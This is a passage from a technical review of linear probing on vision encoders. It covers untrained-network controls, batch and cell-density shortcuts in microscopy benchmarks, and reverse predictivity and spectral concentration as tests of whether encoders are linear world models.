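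The average recall also combines very different results from the databases of known relationships. Across the three subsets, an untrained Small vision transformer averaged 0.32 on CORUM and 0.36 on HuMAP, which both list protein complexes. On Reactome and SIGNOR, which cover pathways and signalling, it averaged 0.05 and 0.04, about the same as chance. Knocking out genes from the same complex may change the images in ways that are unusually easy to detect.

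The choice of untrained network affects the comparison. ResNets did poorly on this test with or without training, and an untrained ResNet-50 averaged only 0.13 on CORUM. Most of the variance in their gene profiles lay along two directions, which made genes hard to distinguish by cosine similarity. Someone who compared OpenPhenom only with an untrained ResNet would have mistaken an advantage of the architecture for an effect of training. Changing the size, patch size or layer of an untrained vision transformer made little difference, and average recall stayed between 0.17 and 0.20.

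Two larger masked autoencoders, MAE-L/8 and MAE-G/8, reached about 1.5 times the recall of the baselines, including the other pretrained models. Both were trained on microscopy images from the biotechnology company Recursion. Their 8-pixel patches are unlikely to explain the higher recall, since untrained transformers gained almost nothing from smaller patches. But the training images were similar to the test images, so part of the advantage may be specific to Recursion's experiments. The models' weights are private, so Svatko and colleagues could not examine their layers or test them on other data sets.

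The paper discloses that one of its authors works for Valence Labs, Recursion's research group. In a post for Valence Labs, that author attributes MAE-G/8's advantage to its scale, biological training data and training recipe, but the comparison does not separate these causes. The results for MAE-G/8 and OpenPhenom together suggest that training an encoder on microscopy images by masked reconstruction can add information about gene knockouts beyond simple image statistics, but is not guaranteed to do so.

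### Tasks on which training helped

Svatko and colleagues found a very different result on ImageNet, where they classified each photograph by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Trained encoders clearly outperformed untrained ones, and only the trained ones improved with depth. On RxRx3-core, deeper layers performed about the same as earlier ones or worse. The contrast is partly due to the choice of encoders, because the ResNets and most of the vision transformers had been trained on ImageNet labels.

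Training also helped on JUMP-CP images of eight drugs from seven laboratories. The score, mean average precision, measures how near the top profiles of the same drug appear when all other profiles are ranked by similarity to a given one. Random rankings score 0.125. The single random layer averaged 0.34 across the five subsets, and pretrained models consistently did better overall.

The benefit of pretraining depended on the drug. For some drugs, no model did much better than chance. Untrained and pretrained models retrieved one drug almost equally well, and only pretrained models retrieved another reliably. An average advantage for pretraining can therefore come from a few drugs with subtle effects. With only eight classes, one such drug can noticeably change the average.

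Another test separated recognising the same drug from recognising different drugs that work the same way. It used 43 mechanisms of action, with two drugs for each. The table shows the percentage of matching pairs of wells that were more similar than 95 per cent of randomly chosen non-matching pairs, so chance is 5 per cent.

| Features | Same drug (%) | Different drugs, same mechanism (%) |
|---|---|---|
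| Pixel statistics | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Untrained ResNet-152 | 27.3 | 11.6 |
| Single random layer | 30.5 | 12.8 |
| Vision transformer trained on photographs, Large | 36.8 | 12.3 |
| OpenPhenom | 37.8 | 11.4 |

Training improved the recognition of individual drugs but not of shared mechanisms. Wells treated with the same drug share any side effects it has, while two drugs with the same mechanism may share only some of their effects. A high score for identifying drugs is therefore poor evidence that an encoder represents how those drugs work.

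The tissue experiments test linear probing directly. In the HEST-1k benchmark, each image shows a small area of stained tissue, and the targets are the measured activity levels of 50 genes in that area. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, first reduces each embedding to 256 numbers. A ridge regression then predicts the gene activity from those numbers. Both steps are linear, so together they form a linear probe. The test images come from patients who are not in the training set.

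The table shows results for four cancers on a version of the benchmark that merges neighbouring areas. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured gene activity, averaged over genes. Each row except the cell counts gives the score of the best model of its kind for each cancer.

| Input to the linear probe | Kidney | Prostate | Skin | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of the cell count | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
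| Untrained encoder, full image | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Trained encoder, cell positions only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Encoder trained on photographs | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Encoder trained on tissue images | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

For kidney cancer, the best encoder trained on tissue scored three times as high as the best untrained one. For prostate cancer, an encoder trained on photographs did only slightly better than the cell count, so most of its score could reflect cell density. For colon cancer, it did no better than the count. Svatko and colleagues tested more tissue encoders than other kinds, and choosing the best of several models inflates the scores a little.

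The averages hide differences between genes. H-Optimus-1, a model trained on more than a million tissue slides, reached correlations above 0.8 for several genes. For several others, its correlations were barely above zero, although a model given only the cells' positions predicted those genes well. Even an encoder with the best average score can therefore miss a simple signal.

### From retrieval to linear probing

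The tests on RxRx3-core, JUMP-CP and ImageNet compared embeddings by similarity or took the labels of nearest neighbours. Unlike linear probes, they did not fit a weight to each coordinate, so a tie in these tests does not imply a tie in linear probing.

Suppose two knockouts differ only in one coordinate of the embedding, which is always 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Another 100 coordinates vary at random with a standard deviation of 3. The useful coordinate adds 4 to the squared distance between wells with different knockouts. The random coordinates add about 1,800 on average, with a standard deviation of about 250, so a well's nearest neighbour will have the same knockout little more often than by chance. A linear probe can put all its weight on the useful coordinate and classify every well correctly.

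Training could create such a coordinate without improving retrieval. OpenPhenom might therefore score higher than an untrained transformer in linear probing on RxRx3-core, even though their recall was about equal. The gap could also shrink on other tasks, because a probe can make better use of an untrained embedding. The two methods can give very different results for the same encoder, as SimMIM's ImageNet scores did above.

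If pixel statistics can identify related knockouts, a linear probe can also use them as a shortcut when the embedding preserves them. A probe score above chance therefore does not establish that the encoder learned anything about cell structure. The knockout results also do not show how much training contributes to probe accuracy. To measure that, researchers have to fit the same linear probe to the trained and untrained embeddings, as in the tissue tests.

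### The untrained ResNet in MorphoHELM

Hayir and colleagues included an untrained ResNet-101 as a lower bound in MorphoHELM, their 2026 benchmark for Cell Painting. They tested whether frozen embeddings could match repeats of the same treatment, drugs with the same mechanism, and genes with related functions. The untrained network did worse than the strongest methods, which were CellProfiler, DINOv2 and a ResNet trained on photographs. The confidence intervals for these three, computed by resampling laboratories and batches, overlapped in most settings.

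This is compatible with the results on RxRx3-core, where an untrained vision transformer performed well. MorphoHELM does not include an untrained vision transformer, and its images and processing are different. Its untrained ResNet is a matched control for the trained ResNet, but not for OpenPhenom or DINOv2, which are vision transformers. On related genes, the trained ResNet had lower enrichment than every method except the untrained ResNet, so training on photographs did not make it competitive on every task.

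CellProfiler matched repeated treatments best in most settings, and DINOv2 usually outperformed the encoders trained on microscopy images. An encoder can therefore beat an untrained network and still add little to hand-designed measurements or a general image model. These rankings also depend on how the features are processed. Hayir and colleagues rescaled all features and reduced them to 64 dimensions, which helped CellProfiler in particular. Without the reduction, the learned embeddings became much more competitive.

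MorphoHELM also uses retrieval instead of linear probes. Its results suggest that the choice of test images matters for probing too, because every method did worse when the matching images had to come from other batches or laboratories. When models had to match drugs with the same mechanism across laboratories, even the best had a smaller share of significant results than the 5 per cent expected by chance.

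### When a probe detects the batch

A batch effect can produce a high score. Suppose, for example, that a study contains 1,000 wells with perturbation A and 1,000 with perturbation B, spread unevenly over two batches.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 900 | 100 |
| Batch 2 | 100 | 900 |

The two perturbations have no visible effect, but images from batch 1 are slightly brighter. A probe that predicts A for bright images and B for dark ones is right for 1,800 of the 2,000 wells. If the researcher assigns wells to the training and test sets at random, both sets have the same imbalance, so test accuracy is also about 90 per cent. Balanced accuracy does not correct for this, because the probe is right for 90 per cent of each class.

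Now suppose the researcher tests the probe on new batches that each contain equal numbers of A and B. The probe predicts A for every well in a bright batch and B for every well in a dark one. It is right half the time, so its accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent. Calculating balanced accuracy within each original batch would have revealed the same problem. In batch 1, for example, the probe gets every A right and every B wrong.

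An untrained control only partly reveals whether a probe is detecting batches rather than perturbations. If brightness is easy to detect, the untrained network also scores about 90 per cent, showing that the result required no training. But suppose the untrained network identifies the batch correctly for only 80 per cent of wells, whatever the perturbation, while the trained network always does. The control then scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 per cent, 16 points below the trained network's 90. Training appears to have added information about the perturbations, although it improved only the detection of batches.

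Control labels can reveal this without new experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two versions for language models, where a probe might use the position of an internal state as a shortcut. The first gives all states at a position the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn only how common each label is there. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels scored higher than those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 comparisons.

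The same method works for batches. Shuffling the labels within batch 1 leaves 900 wells labelled A and 100 labelled B, but the labels no longer depend on the treatment. A probe that uses only brightness scores 90 per cent before and after the shuffle, so its selectivity is zero. A probe that recognised the perturbations perfectly would score 100 per cent on the real labels, and a new probe trained on the shuffled labels would score about 90 per cent. The selectivity would be only 10 points because the design is so unbalanced.

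### Correlates that survive a new batch

Testing on new batches exposes only shortcuts that change from one batch to the next. Detecting other shortcuts requires other splits, as the table shows.

| What the training and test sets do not share | Shortcut that this exposes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Batches | Staining and handling on a particular day | Plate position, cell density |
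| Laboratories | Local microscopes and procedures | Plate position if laboratories share a layout, cell density |
| Plate positions | Effects of the edge and other positions | Batch if both sets share batches, cell density |
| Genes or drugs | Memorised members of a group | Batch if both sets share batches, cell density |

A well's position on the plate can affect model performance more than the laboratory it came from. In MorphoHELM's test with 301 drugs, all models did considerably worse when the matching well had to be in a different plate position than when it had to come from a different laboratory. Even the weakest models found the right drug about ten times as often as chance, so some of the signal did not depend on position.

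Cell density appears in every row because it can be a real and repeatable effect of the treatment. Suppose wells with perturbation B contain 100 cells on average and those with A contain 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups and in every batch. A rule that predicts A for wells with fewer than 85 cells would classify about 93 per cent of wells correctly. It would be just as accurate in a new batch or laboratory, even if the individual cells looked alike. Treis and colleagues cite Seal and colleagues (2026), who predicted the biological activity of drugs well above chance from cell counts alone.

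Treis and colleagues also used their images with blanked-out surroundings to test the role of cell density. They added corner patches whose brightness indicated how many cells the original field contained, and fine-tuned the encoders separately on each version. The table shows the results for SubCell, an encoder for fluorescence microscopy, on RxRx3-core.

| | Full crop | Central cell only | Share of the loss that the density patches recovered |
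|---|---|---|---|
| Matching within the study (mean average precision) | 0.760 | 0.716 | 84% |
| Matching a held-out batch to the others (recall in the top ten) | 0.313 | 0.100 | 8% |

Within the study, the surroundings added little to the score, and density could account for most of what they added. Across batches, the score with only the central cell was less than a third of the score with the full crop, and density recovered very little of the loss. Since the surroundings helped most in the new batch, some information outside the central cell must have carried over, perhaps the appearance or arrangement of neighbouring cells. Treis and colleagues conclude that background signals are specific to a batch, but their results for this encoder do not seem to support that.

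They also fitted a linear probe to predict CellProfiler measurements in the held-out batch. For OpenPhenom on RxRx3-core, using only the central cell instead of the full crop raised the median correlation from 0.311 to 0.432 but lowered recall of the perturbation across batches from 0.121 to 0.035. Across the encoders, brightness and texture were easier to predict than shape. These encoders were all fine-tuned, so the frozen originals might behave differently.

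Better experimental design can weaken these correlations. The JUMP-CP study randomised plate layouts and spread the work over many laboratories. In its images, blanking out the surroundings reduced SubCell's recall across batches only from 0.170 to 0.140. Treis and colleagues think that both the layout and their way of mixing batches during fine-tuning contributed to the small drop.

Randomising positions cannot remove an effect of the treatment on cell numbers. To test whether the probe uses more than density, a researcher can compare it with a probe that receives only the cell count, or test it only on wells with similar counts. If every test well contains between 80 and 90 cells, the count is little help in predicting whether a well received A or B. But the A wells in that range are the ones that lost the fewest cells, perhaps because the perturbation worked poorly in them. A lower score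 on these wells could therefore mean that the probe had relied on density, or that the treatment had a weaker effect in them.

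## Experiments where the true factors are known

A researcher cannot list everything that differs between two wells of cells, so a probe for a drug may rely on cell density or on something nobody measured. With computer-drawn images, the researcher chooses every factor and can vary each one independently. Kutluozen and colleagues used such images to measure how much of an embedding's variance the known factors account for. Their main test is a regression that predicts the embedding from the factors, the reverse of a linear probe.

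### What counts as a linear world model

Kutluozen and colleagues call an encoder a linear world model of a set of factors if its embeddings are a linear function of those factors plus a limited remainder:

e = Az + μ + ε

Here z lists the k factors, rescaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. Column j of A is the change in the embedding when factor j rises by one standard deviation, μ is the average embedding, and ε is the remainder, which must be uncorrelated with z. The factors contribute a variance of ‖A‖², the sum of the squared entries of A. The average of ‖ε‖² must be at most σ²‖A‖², so σ² is an upper limit on the ratio of unexplained to explained variance.

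When σ² = 0, composition is purely additive, so moving an object by a given distance always shifts the embedding by the same vector. The definition becomes easier to meet as σ² grows, so it describes a scale more than a category. Kutluozen and colleagues call an encoder at the far end of this scale a kernel machine. A linear probe can still read the factors from its embedding, but most of the variance is unrelated to them. By the random-features proposition, a wide enough untrained network can be a kernel machine.

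The paper calls the definition strictly stronger than linear decodability, which is true only if A represents every factor. An encoder that stored only an object's size would satisfy the definition with σ² = 0 for size and position together, because the columns of A for position could all be zero. A probe is still needed to show that each factor is decodable.

### Reverse predictivity and its ceiling

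Reverse predictivity is the R² of the best linear prediction of the embedding from the factors:

R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖e − Az − μ‖² / E‖e − μ‖²

E is the average over images. The measure comes from neuroscience, where *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) tested how well the activity of macaque neurons predicts the units of a network. For a linear world model, the measure is at least 1/(1 + σ²), so when σ² = 0.1 it is at least about 0.91.

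A simple construction shows how far the two directions of prediction can diverge. Suppose an embedding consists of k uncorrelated factors, each with variance 1, followed by M other numbers, each with variance s² and uncorrelated with the factors. A probe can copy the factors from the first k positions, so its R² is 1. Reverse predictivity is only

k / (k + s²M)

An embedding with 12 factors and 756 other numbers has 768 numbers in total, as in a Base vision transformer. If s² = 1, the factors carry 12/768, or 1.6 per cent, of the variance. If s² = 0.01, they carry 61 per cent. The factors are perfectly decodable in both cases, so the probe's score is 1 each time. Reverse predictivity therefore depends on the scale of the coordinates, while an unpenalised probe's accuracy does not.

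Even an ideal encoder may be unable to reach a reverse predictivity of 1. Twelve factors can move the embedding linearly along at most 12 directions, so they cannot explain more variance than the 12 directions of greatest variance contain. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along the principal components of the embedding and r is the number of independent factors, the ceiling is

C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

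Dividing reverse predictivity by the ceiling, C, gives the factors' share of the ceiling. In the example with s² = 1, every direction has the same variance, so reverse predictivity and the ceiling are both 1.6 per cent and the share is 100 per cent. With s² = 4, reverse predictivity drops to 0.4 per cent while the ceiling stays near 1.6, so the share is a quarter. The factors can therefore have a high share of the ceiling but account for only a tiny fraction of the total variance. Kutluozen and colleagues report the share alongside reverse predictivity because the ceiling is an upper bound that encoders generally do not reach.

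### Spectral concentration and transfer

Spectral concentration tests whether the factors align with the embedding's leading directions. The researcher keeps the top r principal components, rescales each to variance 1 and computes reverse predictivity again. The result is the fraction of a component's variance that the factors explain linearly, averaged over the r components. If three factors explain 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the variance in the top three components, spectral concentration is 0.6, however much variance each component had before rescaling.

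In the remaining test, the researcher trains a probe on images in one visual style and applies it to images in another. An encoder should pass if it represents position the same way in both styles, which the definition of a linear world model does not guarantee. For example, an encoder that stored position in its first coordinate for one style and in its second for the other could satisfy the definition perfectly within each style but fail the transfer test completely.

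High values of reverse predictivity and spectral concentration are necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen factors.

### A simulation in which every network decodes perfectly

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a small simulation. Each "image" started as a point in a square, so the two true factors were the point's coordinates. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves turned the point into 256 numbers, and a two-layer network turned those into an embedding. The researchers left some networks with random weights and trained others jointly with a linear readout to predict the coordinates.

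A linear probe on the untrained networks reached an R² of nearly 1 once the embedding had about 100 numbers. With 1,024 numbers, probes decoded the factors perfectly from all the networks, trained and untrained. Reverse predictivity was 0.99 for networks trained with strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, and about 0.2 for untrained ones. The trained networks mapped the square onto a nearly flat surface, with 99.6 per cent of the variance in two directions. The untrained networks bent the square into a saddle, but this did not affect the probe's accuracy.

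The value for the untrained networks did not fall towards zero as they became wider. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to imperfections of networks of finite width. However, the two factors already explained 25 per cent of the variance of the 256 cosine waves, and each additional random unit carries some of this linear part, which may be a simpler explanation.

Training without weight decay gave a reverse predictivity of 0.78, although decoding was also perfect. Kutluozen and colleagues expected such a difference, because reading a factor from a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes a weight ten times as large as from one with a standard deviation of 1. A penalty on the readout's weights therefore pushes the factors towards directions of high variance. The experiment penalised all weights in the network, so it does not isolate the effect of penalising the readout. But it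 shows that two networks can learn the same task equally well and still differ considerably in reverse predictivity.

The other two tests distinguished trained from untrained networks less clearly. At a length of 1,024, spectral concentration was 0.71 for the untrained networks and close to 1 for the trained ones. Probes trained on the middle of the square transferred to its outer part almost as well with wide untrained networks as with trained ones.

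### SVG-World

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of drawn scenes, each with four people and two animals. A program places each figure at random within its own lane and draws the same 10,000 layouts in two styles, one underwater and one set in the American West. The people's skin colour and the direction they face also vary, but the main results concern the 12 numbers that give the six figures' positions. The researchers trained the probes on half of the scenes and tested them on the other half.

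Probes on the class token of DINOv3-B/16, the Base-size model, had an average R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the untrained control. Most researchers would take 0.88 as good evidence that the encoder represents position linearly. Much of the gap between the trained encoder and the control came from the fixed ridge penalty, which lowered the control's score more because its embeddings had 14 to 29 times less variance. With a penalty tuned for each encoder, the control reached 0.66 and the trained encoder 0.91.

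Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained encoder and 0.02 for the control. In the trained encoder, the positions therefore left about 4.6 times as much variance unexplained as they explained. In the underwater style, the positions accounted for 0.35 of the ceiling with the trained encoder and 0.05 with the control. Spectral concentration was 0.26 for the trained encoder and 0.03 for the control. Training therefore increased the positions' share of the variance much more than it increased their decodability, but the trained encoder is still far from a linear world model.

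The table compares more encoders, with tuned penalties and scores averaged over both styles. Each cell gives the trained encoder's score, then the untrained control's. DeiT is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions. The last column gives the correlation between true and predicted positions when the probe was trained on the other style.

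| Encoder | Probe R² | Reverse predictivity | Share of ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 Base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 Large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 Base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
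| DeiT Base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP Base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| Raw pixels, 32 × 32 | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | not reported |

The raw-pixel results are the strongest reason for caution. A linear probe on the shrunken images recovered the positions almost perfectly, probably because each figure stays in its own lane, so the brightness at fixed points reveals where it is. The positions also took a larger share of the ceiling in the pixels than in any transformer's class token, although averaging the patch tokens of DINOv3 Base gave a share of 0.47, slightly above that of the pixels. The large gap between trained and untrained transformers may therefore partly reflect how much an untrained transformer scrambles its input.

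Within the DINOv3 family, probes decoded the positions better from larger models, but the positions explained a smaller share of the variance. From Small to Large, probe R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 and reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169. This may be because larger encoders represent more properties of a scene besides position, but three models are too few to establish that. From probe accuracy alone, the larger model would have seemed more organised around these factors.

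The probe R² of the untrained DINOv3 controls also rose with model size, from 0.45 to 0.74, as their embeddings grew from 384 to 1,024 numbers. The random-features proposition predicts a change in this direction. The gap between trained and untrained models shrank from 0.41 to 0.17.

### Transfer between the two styles

For the transfer test, Kutluozen and colleagues subtracted each style's average embedding, then applied the probe trained on one style to the other. With the average patch token of DINOv3 Base and a fixed penalty, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.65 for the trained encoder and 0.23 for the control. Within a single style, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.51. The gap between the two encoders was therefore about as large across styles (0.42) as within one (0.41).

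Kutluozen and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that training produced directions for position that do not depend on style. But the transferred probes were much less accurate in absolute terms. The correlation was 0.46 with the class token and a tuned penalty. After they corrected the scale of the predictions using half of the scenes in the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with about 0.9 within a style.

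The evidence is also weaker for other architectures. Probes on untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as probes on trained CLIP (0.31 and 0.34), and probes on an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than those on the trained one (0.46 and 0.27). Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their overall counts because its untrained version uses normalisation settings not adjusted to images. Even so, its result shows that a probe can transfer between these styles with an untrained encoder. Both styles put the figures in the same lanes, which may help.

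### One face and two faces

An earlier benchmark by the same group, SVG-Faces, shows how much a probe's success can depend on the scene. Each image contains one cartoon face, and probes on DINOv3 Base recovered every measure of the face's geometry with a correlation of at least 0.98. The untrained control did just as well on the face's position and size and on skin colour but nearly failed on the eyes and mouth, so training mattered mainly for small parts.

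Some of the probes also worked outside the range of their training data. When the training images covered only some face sizes, R² for the remaining sizes was 0.96 with the trained encoder and 0.20 with the control. Probes for skin hue failed with both, and probes for skin saturation transferred better with the control.

When images contained two faces that could appear anywhere, R² stayed below about 0.45 for every factor. The probe had to predict, for example, the eye colour of the face on the left. If the two faces swap places, "left" refers to the other face, so no single step in the embedding can represent a change in the left face's eye colour unless the encoder also encodes which face is where. SVG-World largely avoids this problem by giving each figure its own lane.

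### Photographs and standard benchmarks

Kutluozen and colleagues also tested DINOv3 Base and CLIP on photographs of faces from CelebA, using 40 yes-or-no attributes such as whether the person is smiling. The other three data sets in the table show single objects with known factors: simple flat shapes in dSprites, rendered solids in a plain room in 3D Shapes, and objects on a robot arm in MPI3D. Each cell again gives the trained score, then the untrained score.

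| Images | Encoder | Probe R² | Reverse predictivity | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | DINOv3 | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.11 |
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
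| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| MPI3D | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |

The results on CelebA resemble those on SVG-World, so the pattern appears in photographs as well as drawings. The CelebA probes used a fixed penalty, which may again understate how well the untrained networks can do. The 40 attributes include only what annotators recorded, which leaves out much of what varies between photographs.

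On the other data sets, the untrained network often had much higher reverse predictivity than the trained one. Untrained DINOv3 on dSprites is the oddest case. Probes decoded the factors poorly from its embeddings, yet the factors explained 61 per cent of the embeddings' variance. The embeddings varied along only about two directions, and most of that variation was linear in the factors. This network resembles the encoder that stores only size, which can satisfy the definition even though most factors can't be decoded from it.

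In such simple images, position, size and colour account for much of the difference between pictures. On 3D Shapes, the factors explained 84 per cent of the variance of the raw pixels, compared with 17 per cent on SVG-World. If an untrained encoder's output stays close to its input, the factors will explain a similar share of its variance, even though it has learned nothing. High reverse predictivity is therefore no better proof of learning than a high probe score, and it needs the same comparison with untrained networks and raw pixels.

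Kutluozen and colleagues also withheld half of the combinations of two factors from the probes' training data. R² on the withheld combinations was almost the same as on an ordinary split, for example 0.42 on dSprites for trained DINOv3. The failure on new combinations that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in simulations of superposition did not appear here, but these images have only a few factors.

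The result can even change sign depending on how the researcher describes the factors. Hue in 3D Shapes is circular. When Kutluozen and colleagues described each hue by a sine and a cosine, the reverse predictivity of trained DINOv3 was 0.56 below the control's. When they used a single number from 0 to 1, it was 0.08 above the control's. The difference from the control changed sign between the two descriptions in two of the six combinations of encoder and benchmark.

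An encoder can represent a factor faithfully and still have a low reverse predictivity score if it places the factor's values along a curve. Suppose an encoder places each hue at the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, with all angles equally common. A linear regression on the sine and cosine predicts the embedding exactly, so reverse predictivity is 1. A linear regression on the angle θ alone, measured between −π and π, explains at most 3/π², or about 30 per cent, of the variance in the same embedding.

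### A test that ignores unrelated variance

The mixed results on dSprites and MPI3D depend partly on counting all of an embedding's variance. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) used these two data sets and a set of rendered animals, but kept only the directions that linear probes for the known concepts use. They rescaled these directions so that none dominated, then approximated each embedding as a sum of vectors, one per concept value, and computed the R² of this approximation.

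By this measure, trained CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models scored between 0.4 and 0.6. An untrained network scored between 0.12 and 0.42, always lower than the trained models on the same images. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from images and captions. Without rescaling, one strong direction can hide a failure. In one constructed example, the embedding contained no information about one of two concepts, yet it scored 0.99 before rescaling and 0.56 afterwards.

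The two measures also treat curves differently. Uselis and colleagues gave each of ten positions its own vector, so the positions can lie on a curve without lowering the score. Kutluozen and colleagues treat a position as one number, so equal changes in position must produce equal steps in the embedding. An encoder can therefore have a roughly additive structure for the known concepts, as Uselis and colleagues found, while those concepts make up a small part of the embedding.

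Encoders that scored higher on additive structure also tended to have more accurate probes on unseen combinations of concepts. This correlation across models flattened on dSprites and MPI3D, where accuracy was close to its maximum. Probe accuracy alone does not imply additive structure. Uselis and colleagues constructed embeddings with additive scores as low as 0.32 on which linear probes still classify every combination correctly.

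### What a small share of variance leaves open

A concept can account for little of the variance in the embeddings because it is rare. Suppose a concept shifts the embedding by the same vector whenever it is present. If it is present in half of the images, it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times the squared length of that vector to the variance. If it is present in 1 per cent of the images, it contributes 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01 times the squared length, which is about 25 times less. Reverse predictivity would be much lower for a rare concept than for a common one, even if the encoder represents both in the same way.

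A concept that explains little of the variance in a layer can also strongly affect a network's output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

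When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of that layer, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy property but at chance on the hard one. The hard property became readable only when they kept at least four components. They then moved the full internal vectors along the hard property's direction, which reversed the network's output for that property without affecting its output for the easy one. This took a smaller movement than reversing the output for the easy property. The network was therefore using a direction that a summary of the main variance would have missed.

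The share of variance a concept explains also depends on details that have little to do with its importance. Lampinen and colleagues found that properties trained earlier, or more common in the data, tended to explain more variance. When networks learned to name the colour, texture and shape of single objects, colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets, even though colour was the easiest property for both to learn. A low reverse predictivity for a factor therefore rules out a linear world model of it, but does not show that the encoder lacks or ignores the factor.

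### Whether encoders should be expected to pass

Kutluozen and colleagues do not expect pre-trained encoders to be linear world models. An encoder that serves many tasks needs to represent much more than any short list of factors. The spread of variance also limits reverse predictivity. If the variances along 768 principal components fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the top 12 would contain 43 per cent of the total, so no set of 12 factors could score above 0.43. The definition is useful as the end point of a scale, but an encoder that falls short of it is not defective.

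They also argue that training without labels does not push a model towards a linear representation of factors that someone else has chosen. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) identifies conditions under which it does. (Klindt is an author of both papers.) LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to two related views of a scene, while keeping the overall distribution of embeddings close to a standard Gaussian.

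Suppose the scene's factors are independent and Gaussian, and each factor has correlation ρ between the two views. A linear function of the factors then has correlation ρ between views, a purely quadratic one has ρ², and a purely cubic one has ρ³. For ρ = 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Since the Gaussian constraint fixes the variance of each coordinate, the two views' embeddings are closest when every coordinate is linear in the factors. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best possible embedding is the list of true factors up to a rotation or reflection, which is a linear world model with σ² = 0.

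The theorem assumes that the embedding has exactly as many numbers as the scene has factors. Klindt and colleagues also prove that within a broad class of such worlds, only Gaussian factors give this guarantee. In their experiment with a simulated robot arm, probes recovered the two joint angles with an R² of up to 0.95 when the angles were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and reverse predictivity was equally high. With the non-Gaussian movements of an arm carrying out a task, the best setting gave probe R² of 0.80 and 0.78 for the two angles, but reverse predictivity was only 0.50. The theorem concerns the factors that the two views share, which may not be the ones a researcher later wants to probe.

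None of these results covers masked autoencoders. Their loss has no term that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution, and Kutluozen and colleagues did not test any. Reconstruction favours features that account for many pixels, so a masked autoencoder might give a large figure's position a greater share of the variance than DINOv3 does, but that would have to be measured.

None of the images came from a microscope either. Researchers don't know every factor behind a microscopy image, but they could still compute reverse predictivity for the factors they record, such as batch, plate position and perturbation. Biologically important factors may account for only a small share of the variance. In the protein-location test of De Lorenci and colleagues, differences between cell types dominated the distances between embeddings, although a linear probe could still recover the locations.

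## Whether one direction serves across contexts

In the "separable only" arrangement of cubes and spheres, a probe trained on both shapes gets every object's size right, but a probe trained on cubes alone gets every sphere wrong. Testing the cube-trained probe on more cubes would never reveal this error. The cube's embedding moves by (2, 4) as the cube grows, so this probe adds twice the first number in an embedding to four times the second, and treats a higher total as a bigger object. The total is 6 for the small sphere at (−1, 2) and −6 for the big one at (1, −2), so the probe gets their sizes backwards.

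Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived how the error in a new context depends on the angle between the two contexts' steps:

error ≈ Φ(−αL / 2σ)

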